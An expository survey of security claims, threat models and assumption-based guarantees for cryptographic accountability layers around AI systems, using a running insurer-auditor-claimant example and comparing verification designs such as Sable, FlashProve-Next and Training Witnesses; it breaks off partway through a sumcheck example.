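# Security claims and threat models for cryptographic accountability of AI systems

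## What a security claim about an AI accountability system contains

A cryptographic accountability layer is machinery around an AI system that produces evidence of which model ran, on what input and under which rules. Someone who does not trust the system's operator can check that evidence. The layer is meant to let regulators, including those who enforce the European Union's AI Act, audit AI systems while companies keep their models and data private. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025) give another motive in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, which is that a customer who reaches a model only through an online interface cannot tell whether the operator is running the model the customer paid for or a cheaper one.

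A security claim about an AI accountability system is a statement of what the system's evidence guarantees, and against which adversaries. Cryptographers have settled conventions for writing these claims, and without those conventions it is hard to say what would make a claim false.

### An insurer, an auditor and a claimant

Suppose an insurer uses a private model to decide claims, and an auditor has examined and certified the model. A customer files a claim for a burst pipe, and the insurer refuses it.

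The insurer has the most opportunities to cheat. It could show the auditor a careful model and then run a cheaper one. It could falsely declare that the training data contained no postcodes. It could refuse the claim under a rule it adopted last week and later cite the older, published rule, or backdate the decision to meet a legal deadline. The auditor might also cheat, by certifying a model it never ran and, after a scandal, claiming it had certified a different version. The claimant might swap a page of the file after receiving the refusal.

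In cryptographic terms, the insurer is the provider, or prover, because it runs the model and produces the evidence. Anyone who checks the evidence is a verifier, so the auditor and the claimant can both be verifiers.

### The building blocks

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, often 256 bits, called a hash. Changing one comma in the file produces a very different hash. Two files with the same hash must exist, because there are more files than hashes. Such a pair is a collision, and a hash function is collision-resistant if nobody can feasibly find one.

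A digital signature ties a message to the holder of a secret key. The insurer signs its refusal letter with the secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Balan and colleagues explain that, under the usual standard, a cheater who has collected many signed messages still cannot produce a valid signature on a new one.

*Topics in Cryptography (CS 355) Lecture #3* (Rotem, 2023) compares a commitment to a locked, opaque box. The insurer publishes a short value that fixes its model. Later it opens the commitment by handing over the model, and the verifier checks that the model matches the value. The commitment is hiding if the short value reveals nothing about the model, and binding if the insurer cannot open it to a different model.

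An append-only log is a record that its keeper can add to, but in which nobody can change or remove an entry without detection. It is commonly built as a hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the previous one, so an edited entry 40 no longer matches the hash in entry 41. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) chains the actions of AI agents this way and also arranges each batch of entries in a Merkle tree, which is built by hashing the entries, hashing those hashes in pairs, and repeating until one value remains. For each batch, the system posts a 32-byte value, computed from the top of the tree, to a blockchain, a public append-only log that many computers keep in agreement. The tree lets the claimant confirm that their decision is in a batch of 1,024 using only ten hashes, without seeing anyone else's file.

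A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true, such as "the committed model, given this claim file, outputs a refusal", without revealing anything else. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes how a provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and then proves for each output that those weights produced it. Besides revealing nothing else (zero knowledge), such a proof needs completeness (the verifier accepts an honest provider's proof) and soundness (the verifier accepts a false statement only with a small, stated probability, called the soundness error).

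The auditor needs knowledge soundness, which means that a provider whose proof passes must actually hold the model in question. Plain soundness guarantees only that the proven statement is true. Balan and colleagues point out that anyone can prove by counting that the hash function SHA-256 has collisions among 257-bit inputs, without being able to produce one. Similarly, countless files share any given hash, so some file with the insurer's committed hash almost certainly outputs a refusal. The statement "there exists a model with this hash that refuses the claim" is therefore almost certainly true even if the insurer holds no such model, which makes a proof of it worthless.

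Attestation uses a chip that isolates a program from the rest of the machine and signs a statement about the software it is running. According to Allen and colleagues, this ties the program's output to its code. The verifier has to trust the chip and its maker.

### The five parts

Katz and Lindell, in *Introduction to Modern Cryptography*, a standard textbook, give the general form of a security definition: no adversary of a specified power can achieve a specified break. They also require the designer to state every unproven assumption precisely. Add a number for whatever chance of failure remains, and a complete claim about an accountability layer has five parts:

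1. The system and its parties: the procedures, who runs each one, who holds which key, and what the verifier receives.
2. The property: the exact event that counts as a break.
3. The adversary: what the cheater can see, control and compute.
4. The assumptions: what must hold for the argument to work, such as the collision resistance of a hash function.
5. The bound: the highest probability of a break, given everything above.

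The security property is easier to get wrong than it looks. Katz and Lindell ask students to define secure encryption, and the usual first answer is that nobody can find the key. A scheme that ignores the key and sends the message unencrypted meets that definition. Similarly, a recorder that records nothing satisfies the property "nobody can alter a recorded decision without detection". Real designs can have a similar gap. *PerceptFence* (2026), a system for AI assistants that watch a user's screen, includes a hash-chained log whose checking routine detects changes to the entries it still holds but accepts an empty list or one with the end cut off. The paper rightly documents this and claims no defence against truncation.

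A procedure must also be able to decide whether a property holds. In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) bring helpfulness and harmlessness into a cryptographic definition by assuming a yes-or-no test for them, but concede that nobody can define correctness or usefulness algorithmically for general-purpose systems. The claim that a refusal was fair has the same problem, whereas a procedure can check the claim that the refusal came from the model with a particular hash.

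A security claim specifies what the adversary is able to do, but not what strategy it will use, because nobody can list in advance everything a clever insurer might try. The adversary and the assumptions can be described briefly. *Practical and Provably-Secure Commitment*, an early paper on building commitments from hash functions, states both in two sentences: the sender has limited computing power, the receiver has unlimited computing power, and collision-free hash functions exist.

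### Games and reductions

Cryptographers define the property and the adversary together as a security game. A referee follows fixed rules, the adversary does anything within its powers, and a test at the end decides whether the adversary has won. The adversary's advantage is its probability of winning minus the probability that a trivial strategy would win. In the hiding game for commitments, for example, the adversary picks two models, the referee commits to one of them at random, and the adversary guesses which. Blind guessing wins half the time, so the advantage is the adversary's probability of guessing correctly minus one half.

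The security parameter, written λ, sets the length of keys and hashes. A probability is negligible if, as λ grows, it eventually falls below 1/λ, 1/λ², and every other fixed power of 1/λ. For example, 1/2^λ is negligible, but 1/λ¹⁰ is not. Under the textbook definition, a system is secure if every efficient adversary (one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of λ) has negligible advantage.

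That definition suits theory better than audits, because its guarantee holds only "eventually" and the insurer's particular hash length might be too short for it to apply. The lecture slides *Commitment Schemes* (2008) give a concrete definition that an auditor can use, in which a commitment is (t, ε)-binding if no adversary that runs for time t wins the binding game with probability above ε.

A reduction connects a game to an assumption. The proof supposes that a cheater can win the game, then uses that cheater to build an algorithm that solves a problem people believe to be hard. If nobody can solve the problem, no such cheater exists.

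Here is the smallest useful case. The insurer's model sits in a file M, and the insurer commits to it by publishing c = h(M), where h is a hash function. To open the commitment it hands over M, and the auditor recomputes the hash. The slides *Commitment Schemes* (2010) give this construction and the result that it is binding if h is collision-resistant. The binding game goes like this:

1. The referee picks h at random from a family of hash functions and gives it to the cheater.
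2. The cheater works for time t and hands back a value c and two model files, M₀ and M₁.
3. The cheater wins if M₀ and M₁ differ and both open c, that is, if h(M₀) = c and h(M₁) = c.

A win would be worth real money, since the insurer could open the commitment to a fair model for the auditor and to a harsher one when a claimant sues. The collision game is almost the same. The adversary receives h, hands back two files, and wins if they differ and have the same hash. (The referee draws h from a family for a technical reason. For any single fixed function there exists a program with a collision already typed into it, even if no human knows which program that is.)

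Now suppose a cheater, A, wins the binding game with probability ε. Build a collision finder, B, around it:

1. B receives h from the referee of the collision game and passes it to A. What A sees is exactly what it would see in the binding game, so it still wins with probability ε.
2. A hands back c, M₀ and M₁.
3. B throws c away and submits M₀ and M₁ as its collision.

Whenever A wins, the two files differ but both hash to c, so B has found a collision. B succeeds at least as often as A does, in barely more time. Therefore, if nobody can find a collision in time t with probability above ε, nobody can open the commitment to two models in about the same time with probability above ε. The argument doesn't depend on how A works, so the proof covers even strategies that nobody has thought of yet.

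Rotem gives a bound for a close variant in the random oracle model, which idealises the hash as a perfectly random function that everyone can query. A cheater who computes q hashes breaks binding with probability at most (q² + 1)/2^λ, where λ is the length of the hash in bits. This bound is negligible in λ, but the protection it guarantees depends on the values of λ and q. For a 256-bit hash and 2⁸⁰ computations (about 10²⁴), the bound is roughly 2⁻⁹⁶, or 1 in 8 × 10²⁸. For a 128-bit hash and 2⁶⁴ computations, it is slightly above 1 and so guarantees nothing.

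A plain hash is binding, but it doesn't hide data that someone can guess. If the insurer has quietly adopted a model that anyone can download, a competitor can discover this by hashing the download and comparing the results. A hashed field that holds only "approve" or "refuse" can be worked out in at most two guesses. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026), a design for signed receipts of automated policy decisions, gives a similar warning about guessable fields. The standard fix, and the variant that Rotem analyses, is to hash the data together with a fresh random string, which the insurer reveals only when it opens the commitment.

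Kao (2025), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, applies the same method to a fuller record, with k hashed fields for such things as inputs, outputs and environment, and one signature over all of them. Kao proves that a cheater's chance of producing valid evidence for an event the system never signed is at most k times the chance of finding a hash collision, plus the chance of forging a signature. The bound has two terms because there are two ways to cheat. If the cheater's record matches one the system signed, some field contains a collision. If the record is new, the signature is a forgery. The factor k arises because Kao's collision finder guesses which field contains the collision. It could check all of them instead, so the bound can be made slightly tighter.

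Another of Kao's theorems errs in the opposite direction. It states that two different sequences of records cannot end in the same chain value unless someone has found a collision. The chain starts from a string of zeros, and even a collision-resistant hash function could have one known record that, hashed together with those zeros, gives zeros again. A log with that record once and a log with it twice would then end in the same value without a collision. No such record is known for SHA-256, so the theorem is missing an assumption, but the gap does not allow a practical attack. Publishing the number of entries beside the final value closes it. The gap can be found only because Kao wrote the theorem's assumption down.

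### Rewriting "tamper-proof"

Suppose the insurer's website promises a "tamper-proof AI audit trail". A complete claim might read:

For each decision, the insurer writes an entry containing the rule version, the outcome, the time, the hash of the previous entry, and commitments to the claim file and the model. Every hour the insurer posts the latest hash and the number of entries to a public log outside its control. The auditor recomputes the chain and compares it with the public log. Once a posted hash covers an entry, nobody can make the auditor accept a history in which that entry is different, missing or out of order. This guarantee holds against anyone who computes at most 2⁸⁰ hashes, including staff who control all the insurer's machines and keys. It assumes that the 256-bit hash behaves like a random function, that the public log keeps what it receives, and that the auditor reads the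 right log. Under these assumptions, the chance of failure is at most about 2⁻⁹⁶.

The slogan covers only half of the first part, because it names the system but not its parties. The property it states is wrong, because a hash chain cannot prevent tampering. *AuditWeave* (2026), which describes an audit trail for AI-assisted data work, is careful to claim that its system makes tampering evident, not that it stops it. The slogan leaves out the adversary, the assumptions and the bound.

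Leaving the adversary out of a security claim does the most damage. A hash chain exposes an intruder who edits one entry. But someone who controls the storage can edit the entry and then recompute every hash after it. *AuditWeave* acknowledges in its threat model that the chain alone will not reveal this unless its latest hash is also kept outside that storage. The slogan may therefore hold against an intruder but not against the insurer, which is the party the claimant worries about.

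A security claim that omits its assumptions can hide attacks that are harder to notice. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* excludes from its threat model the restoration of an older, internally valid snapshot of the log. An insurer could restore Monday's backup and lose Tuesday's refusals, and all the hashes would still verify. A claimant who kept a signed receipt could still challenge the insurer to produce the matching entry, but the claimant has to know that keeping the receipt matters.

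Test results cannot replace the bound, which has to cover every attack within the adversary's powers. Bindschaedler and colleagues report that their full system detected every edit, deletion, reordering and fork (showing two audiences different versions of the history) in their experiments, with no false alarms. These results are good evidence that the code works as intended, but they cover only the attacks the researchers chose.

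Even the long version does not help a claimant whose refusal never entered the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues protect the events that reach the recorder, but exclude from their goals any guarantee that every event will reach it. They call this missing property "completeness", which is unrelated to the completeness of a proof. To cover such a claimant, the insurer would have to claim a further property, for example that a refusal has no effect unless it comes with proof of its entry in the log.

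## How a threat model says who may cheat and who is trusted

A threat model specifies what a cheater wants, knows and can do, and which parties and components are trusted. The trust boundary separates those trusted parties and components from everything else, which may misbehave in any way the threat model allows. The security guarantee holds only if everything inside the boundary behaves correctly.

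Much research on AI security aims to protect the company that runs the model. Villa and colleagues, for example, describe an attacker by a set of flags. One flag means that the attacker can see the model's internals (a white-box attack, as opposed to a black-box attack through the ordinary interface). Others mean that the attacker can slip material into the training data or into what the model reads when it answers. An accountability layer is instead designed for the possibility that the company itself may cheat. The insurer built the model and supplies its data, so all of these flags are on from the start.

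A defence that works against outsiders can be useless when the provider is the attacker. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) studies cryptographic model certification, in which a provider proves to an auditor that a private model has a property such as accuracy or fairness. The paper contrasts this with data poisoning, where an outsider corrupts at most half of the training data and the provider defends itself. A provider who is the attacker can corrupt all the data or set the model's parameters by hand, and can skip any filtering step that the auditor asked it to run.

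### The cheater's powers

Which cheats a threat model covers depends on what it assumes the cheater wants. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a system that lets customers of an online model check its responses. It targets providers who want to save money by running a smaller model, skipping layers or cutting the hidden reasoning short. It explicitly excludes small changes to an answer by a provider that has already run the full computation. This is reasonable for a customer who is buying text, but an insurance claimant faces a different cheat. The insurer gains little by saving on computation and a great deal by changing "approve" to "refuse" in a letter of several hundred words, a change that FlashProve-Next does not guarantee it will detect.

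A provider's ability to cheat depends partly on when it learns things. In some of their scenarios, Luck and colleagues let the provider see some or all of the auditor's test data before the audit, because auditors often reuse data. A provider that sees the questions before it commits to a model can prepare for them. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that records a training run and re-runs a random sample of its steps. The system decides whether to re-run a step only after the trainer has recorded the result, so the trainer cannot limit its cheating to steps it knows will go unchecked. An adaptive adversary chooses each move based on everything it has seen so far, and Song allows for one over the whole lifetime of a service.

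A threat model has to consider computing power and retries together, because a cheater with a small chance of success per attempt can make many attempts. Song allows the provider to discard a failed proof, change its random values and retry, for up to 2⁶⁴ attempts in total. To keep the cheater's overall chance of success below 2⁻⁴⁰, each attempt must succeed with probability no higher than about 2⁻¹⁰⁴. A lighter mode takes the seed for its random checks from outside the provider, allows only 2³⁰ attempts and accepts an overall risk of 2⁻²⁰. The provider then proves 153 sampled pieces of the computation instead of 315. Song makes no claim about cheaters with quantum computers.

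Liu and Sharma limit retries by giving each run a nonce, a random value used only once, and having the verifier register one attempt per nonce. An abandoned run counts as a rejection. Suppose the system re-runs 1% of the steps and the trainer adds 500 undeclared ones. The sampling misses all of them with probability 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, so a trainer who could restart unnoticed would expect to succeed after about 150 runs. Liu and Sharma add that cheating by repetition would take about 100 full training runs, which they consider impractical. That number fits a run with roughly 460 undeclared steps. A single undeclared step has a 99% chance of escaping the sampling on the first attempt, so the need to repeat runs deters only trainers who add many undeclared steps.

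The number of separate parties in a threat model depends on who can collude and who controls the machinery. Liu and Sharma draw no boundary between the trainer and the proving program that runs beside it, and allow the two to collude. They give the trainer "full user-level control" of the training process, including the script, data, memory and storage. A trainer who owns the computer has more control than this, because they also control the operating system. Song allows the provider to collude with its own customers.

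The provider can also refuse to answer. No proof system can force it to answer, and a refusal contains no false statement to detect.

### Malicious and honest-but-curious parties

A malicious party does anything within its power, including breaking the agreed procedure when that helps. An honest-but-curious party follows the procedure but studies everything it receives to try to learn things it shouldn't. An accountability layer would be pointless against an honest-but-curious insurer, which would run the certified model anyway. The honest-but-curious assumption makes more sense for the party that does the checking.

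Luck and colleagues assume a malicious provider and an honest-but-curious auditor. The auditor may try to work out the insurer's model from the proof, but it chooses its random questions as instructed. A malicious auditor could choose them to extract information about the model. Luck and colleagues assume an honest-but-curious auditor for simplicity, since this lets them prove confidentiality from the weakest form of zero knowledge. They note that the same argument covers a malicious auditor if the underlying proofs are zero-knowledge against one.

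### Five threat models compared

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) gives a way to prove that a committed model produced a given answer from a given prompt, bit for bit. *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) proposes proof-carrying output, in which an AI system returns an answer with a machine-checkable proof that the answer follows from signed inputs under published rules. Anyone who wants to act on the answer must first have independent validators check the proof, and then commit the whole package to an append-only log.

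| System | Who may cheat | With what powers | Who or what is trusted | What is excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solberg's Sable | The provider | Runs the prover; may refuse requests; limited computing power | A registry of commitments; the verifier's own tokenization and nonce | Secrecy of the weights; the origin of text the provider inserts, unless the client can check it |
| Song's FlashProve-Next | The provider, perhaps with customers | Holds all weights, keys and user data; adapts; makes up to 2⁶⁴ attempts | No provider or chip vendor, only cryptographic assumptions | Small changes to an answer; the truth of outside tools' results; exotic cheats built around the system's own checks |
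| Liu and Sharma's Training Witnesses | The trainer, perhaps with the proving program | Controls script, data, memory and storage; limited computing power; one attempt per nonce | The verifier; an attestation engine that signs the records | Forging or altering the attestation engine |
| Luck and colleagues' model certification | The provider | Chooses any training data and parameters; may see audit data early | The auditor, to follow the procedure | Malicious auditors, in the basic version; detecting poisoned data |
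| Avni and colleagues' proof-carrying output | The AI system; whoever acts on its answer | Gives an answer that breaks the rules; later denies or re-dates a decision | The authority that publishes the rules; proof validators; the timestamp; the log | False inputs; wrong rules; free-form prose |

The last column can matter as much to a claimant as the first. Suppose a plumber signs an invoice for work that never happened. Proof-carrying output would still include a valid proof that the insurer's decision follows from that invoice, because Avni and colleagues leave the authenticity of inputs to other methods.

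The entry for Training Witnesses covers two alternative trusted parts. In their proofs, Liu and Sharma assume a secure method of attestation, such as a virtual machine that produces a cryptographic proof of its own execution. Their working system instead uses a deliberately obscured program, which is faster, and runs it on the trainer's computer. They assume that the trainer cannot copy, alter or imitate this program.

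### Sable's three trust anchors

In Sable's threat model, the adversary is the provider, which Solberg calls the server. The provider wants a verifier to accept an answer that the committed model did not produce. The verifier relies on a registry of commitments, its own tokenization and its own nonce. If the provider supplied any of these, it could obtain a valid proof of the wrong statement.

When a model comes out, the registry publishes a commitment to the weights and a hash of every other constant in the calculation, such as the lookup tables. A provider that supplied the commitment itself could commit to a cheap model and correctly prove that this model gave the answer. If it supplied the hash, it could choose the tables and so change the calculation without changing the weights. For an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and recompute both values, so the registry needs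 little trust. By contrast, the verifier in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) must trust the registry where it looks up each signer's public key, because nobody can recompute from public material which key belongs to which company.

Tokenization turns text into tokens, the numbered word fragments that a language model takes as input. Sable's proofs are about tokens, so the client has to convert its own text and compare the result with the sequence in the proof. If the provider did the conversion, it could prove a correct run on a different claim file. The client also needs to see the full sequence, including any instructions that the provider puts in front. Otherwise the provider could add "refuse doubtful claims" without the client knowing, and the proof would still be valid.

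The nonce matters when the model's output is sampled partly at random. Sable derives the random seed from the client's nonce, the prompt, the weight commitment and the settings. Suppose the model refuses the burst-pipe claim in 10% of runs. An insurer that picked the nonce itself could try nonces until one produced a refusal, after about ten tries on average, and the proof would pass every check. If the model always outputs the most probable token, the nonce has no effect, and the provider can harmlessly reuse an old proof for a repeated prompt.

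### Refusals

The provider can regain some of that choice by withholding answers. It can receive the claimant's nonce, work out the answer, and report a fault if it dislikes the result. The claimant then tries again with a fresh nonce. In the example, an insurer that may discard up to 19 answers out of 20 has a probability of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, of getting at least one refusal of the claim that it can send. Solberg suggests that clients count the failures for each prompt, or release a nonce only once the provider has committed to answering.

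An honest provider sometimes has to abandon a proof too. Sable's whole-number version of a model is undefined when an intermediate value leaves its permitted range, and the prover then stops. Solberg tested three models on 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text and 160 adversarial sequences of 4,096 tokens, and none caused a stop. Without an adjustment to the definition, nine rare opening tokens across two of the models would have caused stops. Someone who knows the weights could search for more such inputs, which would give the provider an excuse for stopping. With open weights, the client can check the excuse by running the calculation.

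When the model is private, even an honest provider's failure to produce a proof can leak information, because the failure may depend on hidden values inside the computation. Song shows that an attacker can exploit a failure rate of about one in a million by sending about a million requests. FlashProve-Next therefore allows enough tolerance for rounding that an honest run should never fail for numerical reasons. The provider announces other breakdowns as outages that apply to all customers.

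### Sound proofs that expose the model

A threat model covers a particular property, and a system that protects that property may fail to protect another. Allen and colleagues separate the integrity of an answer from the privacy of the user's prompt. An insurer could prove that the right program produced a decision and still misuse the medical details in the file.

Sable has a similar gap on the provider's side. Its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and each one reveals a small random part of the weights in encoded form. The encoding doubles the length of the data so that any half of it determines the rest. For the largest blocks, each proof opens 153 of 2²² groups of values, so someone who holds T proofs has an expected fraction of 1 − e^(−153T/2²²) of the groups. This fraction reaches one half at about 19,000 proofs, or at 13,700 if no two proofs overlap. An insurer that issued 400 proofs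 a day would pass 19,000 in 48 days, and several claimants could pool the proofs they had received.

None of this helps anyone forge a proof about an open-weight model. But a company that used Sable with a closed model would end up publishing the model, so Solberg restricts the current system to open weights. A closed model would also weaken the argument for soundness, which assumes that the committed weights lie within a fixed range. Anyone can check this for open weights, but the provider of a closed model would have to prove it once for each release, and Solberg has not built that proof. The insurer with its private model therefore cannot use the current version of Sable.

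A single Sable proof can cover a batch of requests, but verifying it requires every prompt and answer in the batch, so a client who checks the proof would see other clients' data. Solberg therefore limits batches to requests from one client, unless the verifier is an auditor with the right to see them all.

### Parties that threat models often leave out

A claimant can't easily detect a dishonest auditor. In the workflow that Luck and colleagues describe, the claimant checks that a decision came from the model the auditor approved, but this check doesn't show whether the audit was honest. An auditor could approve a model that failed, or secretly give the insurer the test data beforehand. The insurer could publish the audit's proof so that claimants can check it themselves, but the proof is about specific test data, and publishing that data would make it unsuitable for the next audit.

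A colluding client can make evidence meant for someone else unreliable. Suppose a claims handler and a claimant want to push through an inflated claim. In Sable the claimant supplies the nonce, so the two can try nonces until the model approves the claim, then show the auditor a valid proof. The proof shows that the model can give this answer, but the auditor has no reason to believe the random choice was fair. An auditor who wants to rely on its fairness should supply the nonce or take it from a source that neither party controls.

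An insider may hold keys, edit storage or set clocks. FlashProve-Next's soundness argument already assumes that the cheater has all the secrets, so stealing them gives a thief no new way to pass a false proof, though the thief can still learn about hidden data. In a system that relies on signatures, by contrast, whoever steals the signing key can sign false records until someone revokes it.

Detecting edits to stored records requires a witness outside the company. The documentation in *NovaFabric* (2026), a recorder for AI agents, states that its log has no outside witness yet and so can show only that the log is internally consistent. *Proof of Execution* (2026), a design for checking the actions of agents, separates failures of cryptography, such as forged signatures, from failures of deployment, such as missing records, undeclared dependencies and clocks that run backwards. An insider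 can cause the deployment failures without breaking any cryptography.

A system that relies on attestation must trust the chip vendor. Song objects that attestation moves trust to the vendor's keys, its internal software and the chip's resistance to leaks, and therefore designed FlashProve-Next so that its soundness does not depend on attestation. An honest provider still depends on the hardware and its software, because the provider's proofs succeed only if calculations stay within published rounding limits. Song found that a default setting of PyTorch, a common software library for AI, broke those limits in 2,268 of 3,024 tested rows for one small model. Such a fault makes honest proofs fail and weakens the privacy guarantee, but it does not let a cheating provider pass verification.

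A verification system can also reduce how much of its hardware anyone has to trust. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, describes a system that needs no chips that all sides trust. Network taps capture the evidence, and powerful machines re-run random samples of the computation. Separate, much simpler devices do the security-critical work of hashing, comparing and controlling the flow of information.

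## Guarantees that need assumptions and guarantees that do not

Most of the threat models above limit the cheater's computing power. A computational guarantee depends on such a limit and on some problem being too hard to solve within it. An unconditional guarantee holds even against a cheater with unlimited computing power. Accountability systems usually contain both, and the difference determines which parts of the insurer's evidence would still be reliable after a mathematical breakthrough or the invention of a much faster computer.

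### Perfect, statistical and computational security

*Statistically Hiding Commitments and Statistical Zero-Knowledge Arguments from Any One-Way Function* (Haitner, Nguyen and colleagues, 2009) distinguishes three grades of security. Under perfect security, an adversary with unlimited computing power does no better than blind guessing. Under statistical security, such an adversary has a negligible chance of breaking the scheme. Computational security limits only efficient adversaries to a negligible chance.

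The standard example of perfect security is the one-time pad. Suppose an insurer wants to send a claimant one bit, 0 for "approve" or 1 for "refuse", and the two already share a secret coin flip. The insurer sends the bit unchanged if the flip was heads and sends the opposite bit if it was tails. An eavesdropper is equally likely to see a 0 or a 1 whatever the decision, so no amount of computing power can recover the decision from the observed bit. A longer message needs one coin flip per bit. Claude Shannon worked out the theory of such systems in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), and the course chapter *Shannon’s Theory of Secrecy Systems* states that perfect security requires a key at least as long as the message.

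A one-time authentication tag is an example of statistical security. The insurer and the claimant share two secret random numbers, a and b, and the insurer sends a message m with the tag a·m + b, calculated modulo a large prime p. Someone who intercepts the message and changes it must supply a new tag. All p possible tags are equally likely to be correct, so even a forger with unlimited computing power succeeds with probability only 1/p.

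Naor (2003), in *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges*, lists both of these among the few notable tasks that need no hardness assumption. His other example is joint computation by several parties, which relies instead on an honest majority and private channels between the parties.

The one-time tag is useless as evidence in a dispute, because the claimant also knows a and b and a court cannot tell which party made the tag. Evidence that outsiders can check normally uses a public key, and an unlimited forger can search for a secret key that matches it. *On the Existence of Statistically Hiding Bit Commitment Schemes and Fail-Stop Signatures* describes a partial solution. In a fail-stop signature scheme, many secret keys match each public key, and even an unlimited forger cannot tell which one the insurer holds. A forged signature almost certainly differs from the one the insurer would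 have made, and the two together prove the forgery. The insurer therefore has statistical protection against framing, but the claimant's protection against false denial is still computational, because an insurer that broke the computational assumption could disown a genuine signature.

Nobody has proved the hardness assumptions. Haitner and colleagues note that a proof would at least have to settle the open question of P versus NP, by showing that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but cannot be found efficiently.

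### Why a commitment cannot be unconditional on both sides

Suppose a commitment scheme is perfectly hiding, and the insurer commits to a model M₀ by publishing c. Because c reveals nothing about the model, any other model M₁ is exactly as likely to produce it. Some random string must therefore produce c from M₁. An insurer with unlimited computing power can find that string and open c to M₁, so the scheme is not unconditionally binding.

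An insurer with unlimited computing power can still cheat if hiding is allowed a small error. Let δ be the statistical distance between commitments to M₀ and commitments to M₁, which is the largest difference in the probabilities that the two assign to any set of values. A commitment to M₁ has probability 0 of falling in the set of values that M₁ can never produce, so a commitment to M₀ falls in that set with probability at most δ. The insurer can therefore reopen an honest commitment to M₀ as a commitment to M₁ with probability at least 1 − δ. Statistical hiding means that δ is negligible, so the insurer almost always succeeds.

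A designer therefore has to choose which property to make unconditional. Rotem describes Pedersen commitments, which are perfectly hiding. Everyone knows two numbers g and h, and the insurer commits to x by choosing a random r and publishing gʳ·hˣ. For example, let g = 2 and h = 3, and keep only remainders after division by 23. Committing to x = 1 with r = 5 gives 96, which leaves 4. But x = 2 with r = 8 also gives 4, and for every x from 0 to 10, exactly one r from 0 to 10 gives 4. The value 4 therefore reveals nothing about x. Finding a second pair of x and r that gives 4 amounts to discovering that 3 equals 2⁸ in this arithmetic. In a group of realistic size, that is the discrete logarithm problem, which cryptographers believe to be hard for ordinary computers. The insurer must not choose h itself, because it could then know the exponent from the start.

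Rotem also gives a scheme that is perfectly binding but only computationally hiding. It uses a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse, that never gives two inputs the same output. The published value therefore matches only one input, but a reader with unlimited computing power could find it. Haitner and colleagues proved that statistically hiding commitments exist whenever one-way functions do. Earlier work had shown the same for statistically binding commitments, so in principle both kinds rest on the same minimal assumption.

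A short commitment to a large model can only be computationally binding, because many possible models share the same commitment. A perfectly binding commitment would have to be at least as long as the model. The usual salted hash is also not statistically hiding if its random string is only as long as its output. It becomes statistically hiding with a 512-bit random string and a 256-bit hash, provided that the hash behaves like a random function.

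The choice matters for audit records because they are kept for years. Haitner and colleagues observe that protocols usually open their commitments while running, so binding has to withstand only the computers of the time, whereas unopened commitments must stay secret long afterwards. They conclude that statistical hiding with computational binding is usually preferable. Audit records differ because the insurer may have to open a commitment in court ten years later, when computers are faster.

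Binding, however, can be renewed if the insurer acts while the old scheme is still secure, by using a stronger scheme to commit to both the same file and its old commitment. Hiding can't be renewed this way, because copies of the old commitment remain in the public log. Statistical hiding is therefore the better choice for medical details, as long as someone is responsible for the renewals. For the field that holds only "approve" or "refuse", perfect binding may be better. A future computer might then reveal the decision, but the claimant already knows it, and the insurer could never change it.

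### Proofs and arguments

In an interactive proof, a verifier asks a prover random questions and then accepts or rejects the prover's claim. MIT's lecture notes *SumCheck* (2026) define such a proof as one in which an honest prover convinces the verifier of a true statement with probability at least 2/3, and no prover, however powerful, can get a false statement accepted with probability above 1/3. Repeating the exchange and taking the majority verdict can make both error probabilities arbitrarily small.

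An argument has the same form, but it is sound only against provers with limited computing power. Convincing "proofs" of false statements may exist in an argument system, as long as finding one takes an infeasible amount of computing power (Thaler, 2023, *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*). Most practical systems called zero-knowledge proofs, including those for AI, are arguments.

In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) present a system that lets a trainer prove how well a private language model scores on an auditor's data. They explicitly require soundness only against efficient trainers. Their definition of soundness covers statements that no weights satisfy, and they infer from it that the trainer cannot substitute other weights. But with a short commitment, preventing substitution requires knowledge soundness, as it did for the insurer's hashed model.

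### The sumcheck protocol

Sumcheck is an interactive proof that a long sum has a stated total. Neural networks consist largely of such sums, because each entry of a matrix product adds up many products of weights and inputs. If a sum has 2ᵐ terms, the prover can number them in binary and describe them by a polynomial f with m variables, which gives each term's value when the variables take that term's binary digits. All calculations take place in a finite field F, for example the remainders after division by a prime. Let d be the highest power of any one variable in f. The protocol runs as follows:

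1. The prover states the total and sends g₁, a polynomial in x₁ alone, found by adding up f over all 0/1 values of the other variables.
2. The verifier checks that g₁ has degree at most d and that g₁(0) + g₁(1) equals the stated total. It then sends a random field element r₁.
3. The prover fixes x₁ = r₁ and sends g₂, a polynomial in x₂ found in the same way. The verifier checks that g₂(0) + g₂(1) = g₁(r₁) and sends a random r₂.
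4. They continue through all the variables. At the end, the verifier computes f(r₁, …, rₘ) itself and compares it with gₘ(rₘ).

MIT's notes illustrate this with f = x₁ + x₂ and remainders after division by 7. The four terms are 0, 1, 1 and 2, so the true total is 4. In the notes, the prover states the true total and cheats only in the second round. Suppose instead that it states a total of 5.

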